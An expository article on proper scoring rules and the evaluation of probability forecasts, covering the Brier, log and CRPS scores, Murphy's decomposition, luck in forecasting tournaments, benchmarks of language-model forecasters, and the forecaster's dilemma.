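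I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. The term "proper" apparently first appeared in a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. In 1971 Leonard Savage described how to construct proper rules in general, but he called his account "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, made it rigorous and extended it to forecasts of almost any kind. The journal version of 2007 became the standard reference. By the time of Waghmare and Ziegel's review, statisticians were also fitting models to data with proper rules, choosing the model whose probabilities score best on past outcomes.

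### Savage's construction

To build a proper rule for a yes-or-no event, draw any convex curve *G* over the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never bends downwards. When a forecaster reports *q*, draw the straight line that touches the curve at *q*. If the event happens, the score is the height of that line at 1. If it doesn't, the score is the height of the line at 0. In symbols, with *G*′ for the slope of the curve,

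$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q)$$

A forecaster who believes *p* expects to score the height of the line at *p*, since averaging the two ends with weights *p* and 1 − *p* gives the point between them:

$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0) = G(q) + (p-q)\,G'(q) \le G(p)$$

The inequality holds because a convex curve never goes below a line that touches it without crossing it. Reporting *p* gives the forecaster an expected score on the curve. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report gives a lower expected score, so the rule is strictly proper.

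The Brier score, with its sign changed so that higher is better, comes from *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). At Alice's forecast of 0.6, the curve has height −0.24 and slope 0.2, so her tangent line reaches −0.16 at 1 and −0.36 at 0, the negatives of 0.4² and 0.6². Bob's line touches the curve at 1, where its height is 0, and falls to −1 at 0. At the true chance of 0.6, his line has height −0.40 and Alice's has height −0.24. The log score comes from *G*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

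Savage's construction yields every proper scoring rule of interest. Under any scoring rule, the expected score for a fixed report is a straight line in *p*. If the rule is proper, the honest forecaster's expected score at each *p* is the highest of these lines. These highest points form a convex curve, because the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. The line for each report touches the curve where *p* equals that report, as the construction requires. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem adds only mild conditions, chiefly that scores are finite except when a forecaster gave zero probability to something that happened.

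The picture also shows why the rule that awards a score equal to the probability given to the outcome fails. Under this rule, an honest forecaster expects *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is a convex curve, but the rule's straight lines cross the curve instead of being tangent to it. Replacing these lines with the curve's tangents gives a score of 1 minus twice the Brier score, which is the Brier score on another scale.

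An honest forecaster who gives an event probability *p* expects an accuracy equal to the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which forms a V-shaped curve. All forecasts above 50% lie on the right arm of the V, which is straight, so they earn the same score for a given outcome. Accuracy is proper because an honest forecaster can't expect to do better by lying, but it isn't strictly proper because a forecaster who believes 60% loses nothing by reporting 90%.

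Another consequence of convexity, which MacKay (2025) emphasises in *Who has the best probabilities?*, is that extra information can't make a forecaster's expected score worse. In the best-of-three series, the friend who has heard nothing says 0.5 and expects a Brier score of 0.25. The friend who knows who won the first game says 0.75 or 0.25 and expects 0.1875. The friend who has seen the final score expects 0.

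Any convex curve gives a proper scoring rule, so a judge can design one for a particular purpose. For an earthquake forecaster, MacKay suggests paying 1 − *q* in every period, where *q* is the forecast probability, and adding ln *q*, which is negative, if an earthquake strikes. The forecaster again expects to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the usual pay by about a tenth but reduces the penalty after an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3.

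### Prizes that undo a proper rule

A proper rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters want the best expected score, and many reward schemes give them a different goal. Suppose a weather service pays a bonus whenever a forecast's Brier score is below 0.1. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% and says so will score 0.16 at best, and so can never win the bonus. Saying 70% scores 0.09 if it rains, so the forecaster will exaggerate. MacKay advises making the bonus proportional to the score.

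Prizes for finishing first also give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs forecasting contests for football tournaments, and he was leading the first one with a few games to go. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. He then noticed that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds. The runner-up, his head of department, had been taking his forecasts from those odds. A player who is behind has the opposite incentive, to submit bold forecasts and hope to be lucky. MacKay recommends collecting every forecast before the contest begins.

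Forecast scores are often reported as an improvement over a baseline, such as the Weather Bureau's 21% improvement over the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the baseline's score also depends on the outcomes. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the gain from gaming the ratio becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

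### Where the Brier and log scores disagree

Any two strictly proper rules give the best expected score to the same forecast, but they can penalize other forecasts by different amounts. The difference is greatest near 0 and 1. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The Brier penalty for being wrong rises only from 0.980 to 0.998.

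Suppose Grace and Henry forecast many events, half with a 50% chance and half with a 1% chance. Grace says 55% for the first half and 1% for the second, while Henry says 50% and 0.1%. Grace's error worsens her expected Brier score on the 50% events by 0.0025, and Henry's worsens his on the 1% events by only 0.00008, so Henry ranks higher. Under the log score, Grace's error worsens her expected score on those events by 0.005 and Henry's worsens his by 0.014, so Grace ranks higher. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

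MacKay explains the log score's harshness in terms of betting. Suppose a bookmaker treats Alice's events as 50–50 and doubles the stake of anyone who wins. Alice knows the chance is 60%, and her money grows fastest in the long run if she stakes 20% of it each time. If she wins 60 bets out of 100, she ends up with about 7.5 times her starting money. The logarithm of her fortune grows by 0.020 per bet, which equals the gap between her expected log score of −0.673 and the bookmaker's −0.693. Bob would stake everything every time and go bankrupt at his first loss, which corresponds to the log score's infinite penalty.

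The log score is less suitable when a forecaster has made a thousand good forecasts and one careless forecast of 0% for an event that then happened, because the average score is minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

When a question has more than two outcomes, the rules also differ in whether they count the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't occur. MacKay imagines six people forecasting a football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. In this table the Brier score is half the sum of the squared gaps over the three outcomes, so it still runs from 0 to 1.

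| Forecaster | Brazil wins | Draw | Brazil loses | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| D | 55% | 45% | 0% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| E | 33% | 33% | 33% | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| F | 0% | 100% | 0% | −∞ | 1 |

D gave Brazil's win a higher probability than C did, but C has the better Brier score because D put all the remaining probability on a draw, while C split it between a draw and a loss. MacKay finds this rather unfair. The log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, so D scores better than C, and C ties with B.

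When there are three or more outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a rule awards *s*(*q*) when that probability was *q*. If a forecaster who has been reporting their true beliefs shifts a small amount of probability from a draw to a win, the expected gain is proportional to *p* *s*′(*p*), where *p* is the probability of a win, and the expected loss is proportional to the same expression with the probability of a draw. Honest reporting maximizes the expected score only if these are equal for every pair of probabilities, so *p* *s*′(*p*) must be constant, which makes *s*(*p*) a multiple of ln *p* plus a constant.

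But people also act on the probabilities of outcomes that don't happen, so a judge who cares about those people has a reason to count these probabilities. Someone offered a ticket on the draw for 40 cents would have bought it on D's advice and lost the money, but would have declined it on C's. With only two outcomes the dispute disappears, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

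### What a Brier score means to users

Choosing between scoring rules is easier when each score can be interpreted in terms of decisions. In the cost-loss model, let a user's loss be 1 and the cost of protection be *c*, so that *c* is also the user's probability threshold for protecting. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) defines regret as what the user spends beyond what they would have spent with a perfect forecast. A user who protects when the event doesn't happen has a regret of *c*. A user caught unprotected loses 1 but would have spent *c* with a perfect forecast, so the regret is 1 − *c*.

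Now suppose that many users hear the forecast *q*, act on it, and have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with thresholds below *q* protect. If the event happens, only the users with thresholds above *q* have any regret, and if it doesn't, only those below *q* do. The averages over all users are

$$\int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2, \qquad \int_0^q c\,dc = \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

Either way, the average regret is half the Brier score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of one half, but the costs in their table require it.

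Suppose 100 such users each have 100 to lose. A 30% forecast leads 30 of them to buy protection at an average price of 15. If the day is dry, they have wasted 450 in total, or 4.5 per user across all 100, which equals 100 × 0.3²/2. If it rains, the other 70 each lose 100 when they could have bought protection for 65 on average. Their regret totals 2,450, or 24.5 per user, which equals 100 × 0.7²/2.

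This shows how much worse the score gets when a probability is turned into a single answer. If the chance is *p*, replacing it with 0 adds *p*² to the expected Brier score, and replacing it with 1 adds (1 − *p*)². The 100 days of rain forecasts used earlier for the trader, the painter and the couple have an average Brier score of 0.139 as probabilities. Rounded to 0 or 1, they score 0.20, the share of days on which they are wrong. Always giving the base rate of 32% scores 0.218, so rounding removes more than three quarters of the forecasts' improvement over the base rate.

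A user who has kept records can recover some of this loss. The records show that it rains on 16% of the days after "no rain" and on 70% of the days after "rain", and using those probabilities instead of 0 and 1 improves the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.156. Most of the loss came from treating a single answer as certain, but the remaining gap between 0.156 and 0.139 reflects information that rounding permanently removed. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, describes the same pattern in its own products. Adding a spread based on past errors makes its single high-resolution forecast more valuable, but in the medium range it is still less valuable than a set of forecasts that shows the uncertainty of the particular day.

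Other proper rules correspond to other mixtures of users. Accuracy counts only users with a threshold of exactly one half. The log score gives each threshold a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is 4 in the middle and about 101 at a threshold of 1%. With these weights, the total regret when the event happens is

$$\int_q^1 \frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = -\ln q$$

The log score therefore suits a judge concerned with users who can protect themselves cheaply against enormous losses. The difference between 0.1% and 1% matters a great deal to those users, and Henry's forecasts would serve them badly.

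Critics have also attacked the Brier score's even spread across thresholds. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that it includes thresholds no doctor would consider. When a doctor decides whether to biopsy a lymph node, for example, the plausible range is narrow. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and propose averaging regret only over a stated range, such as 5% to 20%. Such a rule gives forecasts of 30% and 90% the same score for the same outcome, because every doctor with a threshold in that range would order the biopsy in both cases. That is sensible if the score serves only this decision, but it is a serious gap if someone later uses the same probabilities to choose between treatments.

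Researchers seldom make this choice explicitly. Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort the measures in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used the log score.

### Scores for quantities

A predictive distribution for tomorrow's temperature spreads its probability over infinitely many values, so any exact value has a probability of zero. The log score therefore uses the density, which is the probability per degree near a given value. If the forecast is a bell curve centred on 23°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, the density is 0.20 at 23°C and 0.12 at 21°C, and the log scores for those temperatures are −1.6 and −2.1.

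When the instrument records only whole degrees, a forecaster can cheat a score based on densities. The forecaster puts extremely narrow spikes at 21, 22 and 23, where the density can be made as high as the forecaster likes. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting challenge. The judge can prevent it by scoring the probabilities of the recorded values instead of the densities.

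Scoring a forecast by the density itself, without the logarithm, repeats the mistake from the die. Gneiting and Raftery showed the effect on 16,015 real forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. Each forecast was a set of five computer runs looking 48 hours ahead. The average of the five runs missed by 3.30 millibars (the square root of the average squared error), while the runs differed from one another by only 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set into a bell curve and used different scoring rules to choose the curve's width as a multiple of the spread of the runs. Under four proper rules, the best multiple was between 1.6 and 2.4, which reflects that the runs were too close together. Scoring by the density gave 0.05. Scoring by the probability within one millibar of the outcome, which other researchers had done to evaluate weather forecasts,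 gave 0.02. Both of these improper rules therefore gave the best scores to forecasts that were almost certain.

The log score favoured the widest curves, at 2.41 times the spread, because on some days the five runs agreed closely and were all wrong. Many meteorologists prefer a rule that gives credit for being close. In football, for example, a draw is closer to a Brazilian win than a Brazilian defeat is. A judge can give credit for this by adding the Brier scores for two yes-or-no questions, whether Brazil wins and whether Brazil avoids defeat. When Brazil wins, D's forecasts of 55% and 100% score 0.20, and C's forecasts of 50% and 80% score 0.29. Lower is better, so D beats C on this ranked score, as MacKay thought he should.

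The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, does this for a quantity by asking whether the outcome will be at most *x*, for every possible *x*. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that it will, and *y* is the outcome, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

where the symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 when it isn't. Each value of *x* contributes a Brier score, and the integral adds them up. Lower is better, and the result is in the units of the quantity.

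The same formula applies to a point forecast if it is treated as a cumulative distribution that jumps from 0 to 1 at the forecast value. If the forecast is 23°C and the day's high is 21°C, the forecast and observed distributions differ by 1 for every *x* between 21 and 23 and are equal everywhere else, so the score is 2, the absolute error. A bell curve centred on 23°C with a standard deviation of 2°C scores 1.2 on the same day. If the high is exactly 23°C, the point forecast scores 0 and the bell curve scores 0.47.

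CRPS thus lets a judge compare point forecasts and probability forecasts on one scale. For the day with a 70% chance of no rain and a 30% chance of 10 millimetres, the best point forecast, zero, has an expected absolute error of 3. The full distribution scores 0.9 if the day is dry and 4.9 if it is wet, for an expected score of 2.1.

Days with a wide spread of possible outcomes produce larger CRPS scores and so dominate the average. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a rescaled version that corrects for this. They also describe versions that give some values of *x* more weight than others, so that someone interested in storms can emphasize high wind speeds.

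Some forecasters give only a range. For a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, with a 10% chance on either side, the *interval score* is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. A forecast of 20°C to 26°C scores 6 if the day reaches 24°C and 26 if it reaches 28°C. As with the percentiles of bread sales, raising the upper end improves the expected score only while the chance of a hotter day is above one in ten. For a range meant to contain the outcome a share 1 − α of the time, the multiplier is 2/α.

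Checking that the ranges contain the outcome as often as they should and then choosing the narrowest may not be enough. Gneiting and Raftery tested this approach on 100,000 simulated forecasts of a quantity that was easier to predict at some times than at others. They compared three methods, each meant to produce ranges that contain the outcome 95% of the time.

| Method | Ranges containing the outcome | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
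|---|---|---|---|
| True 95% range, given the latest value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Range with the smallest possible average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest method reduces its width by shrinking its range to a single point when uncertainty is greatest, which is when a user most needs a range. The true range gets the best interval score because the score also accounts for how far each miss was.

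No proper rule can check everything about a distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, another exists with almost the same expected score but a very different tail, the part describing the most extreme outcomes. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent average score on daily rainfall and still be badly wrong about the chance of a once-in-a-thousand-year flood.

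## Calibration, difficulty and luck in forecast scores

People often complain that probability forecasts can never be wrong, and this is nearly true of a single forecast, since one outcome can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecaster can reply that there was a 30% chance of a dry day. A long record of forecasts is a stronger test. Suppose the forecaster says 70% on 100 days and it rains on 50 of them. If 70% had been right each time and the days were independent, the chance of 50 or fewer wet days would be less than one in ten thousand, so either the forecaster was extremely unlucky or the 70% was wrong.

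### Splitting the Brier score

Checking frequencies like this tests calibration, but an average Brier score also depends on how predictable the weather was and on how well the forecaster told wet days from dry ones. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to separate these parts. The judge first groups the forecasts by the probability stated. Suppose the forecaster gave the probability *q*<sub>k</sub> on *n*<sub>k</sub> of *N* days, it rained on a share *f*<sub>k</sub> of those days, and it rained on a share *f* of all the days. Then

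$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-f)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Meteorologists call the last two terms resolution and reliability.

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. A careful forecaster says 10% on 50 days, 5 of them rainy, and 50% on the other 50, 25 of them rainy. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each group's frequency differs from the overall 30% by 20 percentage points, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Both stated probabilities match the frequencies, so the calibration error is zero and the score is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. A bolder forecaster who sorts the days into the same two groups but says 20% and 80% has a calibration error of 0.05 and a score of 0.22, slightly worse than the 0.21 of a forecaster who says 30% every day.

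| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (10% and 50%) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Bold (20% and 80%) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Base rate (30%) | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The bold forecaster knows as much about the weather as the careful one, yet scores worse than someone who knows only the base rate.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter derivation than Murphy's and makes the terms easier to interpret. The method replaces each forecast probability with how often the event followed it, so the bold forecaster's 20% becomes 10% and 80% becomes 50%. This corrected record scores 0.17. The calibration error is the improvement from this correction, 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05. Discrimination is the corrected record's improvement over always forecasting the base rate, 0.21 −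 0.17 = 0.04. The same subtraction works for other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to every proper scoring rule.

Short records distort both the calibration and discrimination terms. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 30% on ten days will often see two or four wet days instead of three, and the formula will report an average calibration error of 0.021 (0.21 divided by 10) purely by chance. If every forecast is a different number, each group contains a single day and its frequency is 0 or 1. The corrected record then looks perfect, and the formula credits the forecaster with complete discrimination. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns that a split computed from past forecasts generally overstates what correcting them could achieve.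 Judges usually pool similar forecasts, such as everything from 20% to 30%, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the score. Siegert points to the alternative of correcting the forecasts with a smooth curve fitted to the whole record.

### Why calibration is not enough

The forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing they couldn't find in the climate records. A judge who looked only at calibration would rank this forecaster the same as the careful one.

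*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an uninformative forecaster is better calibrated than an informed one. One of 100 cardinals will become pope, and a separate question asks about each cardinal's chances. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the front-runners wins. One in five of the 10% forecasts came true, which looks like poor calibration. Under Murphy's split, the informed forecaster has a calibration error of 0.0005 and a discrimination of 0.0019. Because the discrimination is larger than the calibration error, the informed forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

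The informed forecaster also could not have looked calibrated. Either one front-runner would win, for a frequency of 20%, or none would, for 0%. All 100 questions depend on a single election, and it takes many elections to show whether 10% was a good forecast for a front-runner.

For quantities, the usual calibration check is whether about a tenth of outcomes fall below the forecaster's 10% mark, a fifth below the 20% mark and so on. Gneiting and colleagues, adapting an example by Hamill, simulated a forecaster who passes this check with faulty forecasts. He assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One aims too high, another aims too low, and the third gives too wide a range. Their faults cancel, so the share of outcomes below any mark is within 0.0032 of the right figure. Gneiting and colleagues therefore advise judges to look for the narrowest predictive distributions among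 calibrated forecasters. A proper score takes both calibration and narrowness into account.

### The lowest score a forecaster can expect

Even a forecaster who knows an event's true probability *p*, meaning the best probability that the available information supports, can't expect a Brier score of zero. The expected score for reporting *q* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², and reporting *p* removes only the second term. The lowest expected score is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. In the rain example, if 10% and 50% were the best probabilities anyone could have given, the lowest expected score was the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17, so the careful forecaster did as well as possible.

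Outside games of chance, nobody knows *p*, so a judge can't subtract the floor from a real forecaster's score. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by asking AI models about simulated worlds, including a city, a strategy game and an epidemic. They ran each world to a certain point, saved it, and replayed what followed 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster struck the city in 120 replays, its probability was about 12%. A model that forecast 20% received an excess score of (0.20 − 0.12)² = 0.0064, whatever happened in any one replay.

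The replays start from the simulator's full state, while the models are given only a written report, so even the best possible forecast from the report might not bring the excess to zero. But some of the excess was avoidable. For the epidemic without vaccination, Lee and colleagues also made a forecast with standard epidemic equations, using only figures in the report, and only 7 of the 24 models beat it.

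### Comparing forecasters on different questions

The lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect depends on the questions, so a lower score doesn't always mean a better forecaster. Someone who answers only questions with a true probability of 10%, and is always ten percentage points off, averages 0.10. Someone who gives exactly the right probability on questions with a 60% chance averages 0.24. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

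Mixing easy and hard questions in one test creates a related problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% on all the other questions, for an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). Another says 5% for every rare event but improves the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster scores better, although a user who fears rare disasters would much prefer the first. Under the log score, the two would almost tie, at −0.35 and −0.34, if the second forecaster's improvement came from calibrated forecasts of 18% and 82%.

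Judges account for difficulty by comparing each forecaster with a baseline on the same questions, the simplest being the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six language models without search access on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the later half of the questions, always giving the base rate scored 0.216, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data ended before those questions resolved, scored 0.183, while a small Qwen model scored 0.234. Without the baseline, 0.234 might look respectable, since it beats the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

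The topic of the questions affected scores more than the choice among the four Claude models tested. Opus 4.1 scored (lower is better) 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport. When Li and colleagues compared pairs of Claude models on the same questions, no average gap exceeded 0.009. A test with more weather questions could therefore make a weaker model appear better than a stronger one tested on different questions.

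A base rate can also be too easy to beat. Siegert examined computer forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe, made up to three months ahead for the years 1983 to 2009. Their average CRPS, the score for predictive distributions, was 0.138°C. A forecast that gave the same long-run distribution every year scored 0.22°C, which makes the computer forecasts look very skilful. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple formula based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18°C, which cut the computer forecasts' apparent advantage by about half.

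Forecasts by other people are a more demanding baseline. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which studies forecasting tournaments, takes each forecast's Brier score and subtracts the score of the median of the 11 forecasts before it, all by different people. Suppose the crowd gives an event 90% and it doesn't happen. Someone who said 80% has a poor Brier score of 0.64, but the crowd's is 0.81, so the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.17. Subtracting the crowd's score keeps a proper scoring rule proper, because forecasters can't change earlier forecasts by misreporting their own. When there is no crowd, a judge can estimate the question's difficulty instead. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the adjusted score on ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds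 back the average difficulty.

The price on a prediction market can serve as the crowd's forecast. Paleka and colleagues want tests of AI forecasters to measure the edge over the crowd, because a model that finds the market price can match human performance by copying it, but its edge would then be zero.

Comparing scores with a baseline doesn't remove every difference between question sets. Dividing by the baseline score, as meteorologists often do, changes how much each mistake counts. MacKay compares a place where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on one day in ten. A forecaster who is always ten percentage points off loses 0.01 in both places, but that is 4% of the baseline score in the first and 11% in the second. A forecaster's lead over the crowd likewise depends on how careful the crowd was.

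### How much luck remains

Suppose many independent events each have a 60% chance. Alice says 60% every time and Frank says 70%. When an event happens, Frank beats Alice by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16), and when it doesn't, Alice beats Frank by 0.13 (0.36 against 0.49). On average Alice leads by 0.6 × (−0.07) + 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.01. But her lead on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.098, nearly ten times as large. Over *n* questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.098/√*n*. For the expected lead to equal two standard errors,

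$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.098}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 384$$

so it takes roughly 400 questions to tell a 60% forecaster from a 70% one.

Frank finishes ahead whenever more than 65% of the events happen, which has a probability of about 13% over 100 questions and 2% over 400. Even with 400 questions, Alice's lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of a lead that large requires nearly 800 questions. If Frank had said 65%, it would have taken about 1,500 questions, rather than 400, to give Alice a roughly even chance of a two-standard-error lead.

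MacKay gives a rule for real contests, where nobody knows the true probabilities. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores over *N* questions is at most δ/√*N*. For forecasters who typically differ by 0.1, that limit is 0.01 over 100 questions, so a gap below 0.02 could easily be luck.

MacKay applied this reasoning to his department's contest for the 2010 football World Cup, which had 64 matches. He won with an average score of 0.298, compared with 0.327 for someone who gave every match the historical frequencies of wins, draws and defeats. He beat second place by only 0.002 and concluded that he had probably been lucky. He thought the scores could rank players confidently only to within about three to five places.

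Luck matters more in a large forecasting tournament than in a contest between two people. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. About three quarters of the time, a contestant whose forecasts were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one whose forecasts were typically off by 15. When 300 contestants competed, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

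The best contestants all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants scatter around the true probabilities, and some happen to err towards what occurs. Suppose every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster always averages 0.25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 0.26, but has about a 15% chance of scoring below 0.25 over 100 questions. If 200 such people enter, around 30 of them will finish ahead of the perfect forecaster.

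The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave everyone typical errors between 15 and 45 points, the better forecasters won more often, though less often than he had expected. He also concedes that real contestants see the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction, so their forecasts scatter less than his simulated ones. Repeated success is better evidence of ability than one victory. Aldous quotes research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who picked "superforecasters" for doing well in a tournament and found that they stayed accurate over hundreds of further questions. But he thinks the assumption that one good tournament shows ability still deserves scrutiny.

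All of these calculations assume independent questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a test in which a model with information up to September 2024 forecasts American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the November 2024 presidential election. In an extreme version, 100 events all happen if one party wins and none happen if it loses. An honest forecaster who thinks either result is equally likely says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A forecaster who treats that party's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1, and so has a 50% chance of a perfect record despite a much worse expected score. The 100 questions reduce the effect of luck no more than a single question would. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore lists independent outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set. Paleka and colleagues recommend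 testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single election or pandemic decides the result.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

People often judge forecasters by single events, asking who foresaw the financial crisis or why nobody warned of a flood, and rarely examine a forecaster's whole record. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. After a trial over their failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

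Judging forecasts only when disaster has struck rewards people who always predict disaster. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes in his 1884 experiment. Someone who forecast a tornado in all 2,803 cases would have caught all 51, and a judge who looked only at those 51 would rank that person above Finley. Probability forecasts have the same problem. If a judge scores only the events that happened, the Brier score for each is (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the forecast probability, so a forecast of 100% scores best whatever the forecaster believes.

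Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, and demonstrated it for forecasts of quantities using 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. Another, the "extremist", had the same knowledge but raised every forecast by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Average absolute error, all cases | Average absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
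|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The reversal also occurred for full predictive distributions scored with CRPS and the log score. A forecaster judged only on outcomes above some threshold does best by dropping the part of the predictive distribution below it and rescaling the rest to total 100%. Someone who believes there is a 2% chance of a flood, and is judged only when floods occur, would then score best by forecasting as though a flood were certain.

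Real economic forecasts show similar distortions. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Across all quarters, a model that allowed economic relationships to change over time forecast growth best. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model with fixed relationships did better. For the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models implausibly appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

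For yes-or-no questions, the judge can avoid the dilemma by scoring every forecast, including warnings of disasters that never came. For quantities, a weighted proper score can emphasise extremes without discarding the ordinary cases. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each Brier score inside the ordinary CRPS by a weight *w*(*x*):

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

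To focus on heavy rain, a judge could set the weight to 1 above 50 millimetres and 0 below. The score then depends only on the probabilities given to heavy rain, but it covers every day, so it penalises an alarmist on each dry day. In the simulation, with weight only on the range containing the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

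Weighted scores can't make up for a shortage of extreme events. A third forecaster in the simulation, who always gave the long-run distribution, scored 0.019, almost the same as the perfect one. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasters. If no outcome in the record exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave the least probability to exceeding it gets the best weighted score. A forecaster who dismissed the chance of a great flood would then score better than one who judged it correctly, as long as no such flood occurred.

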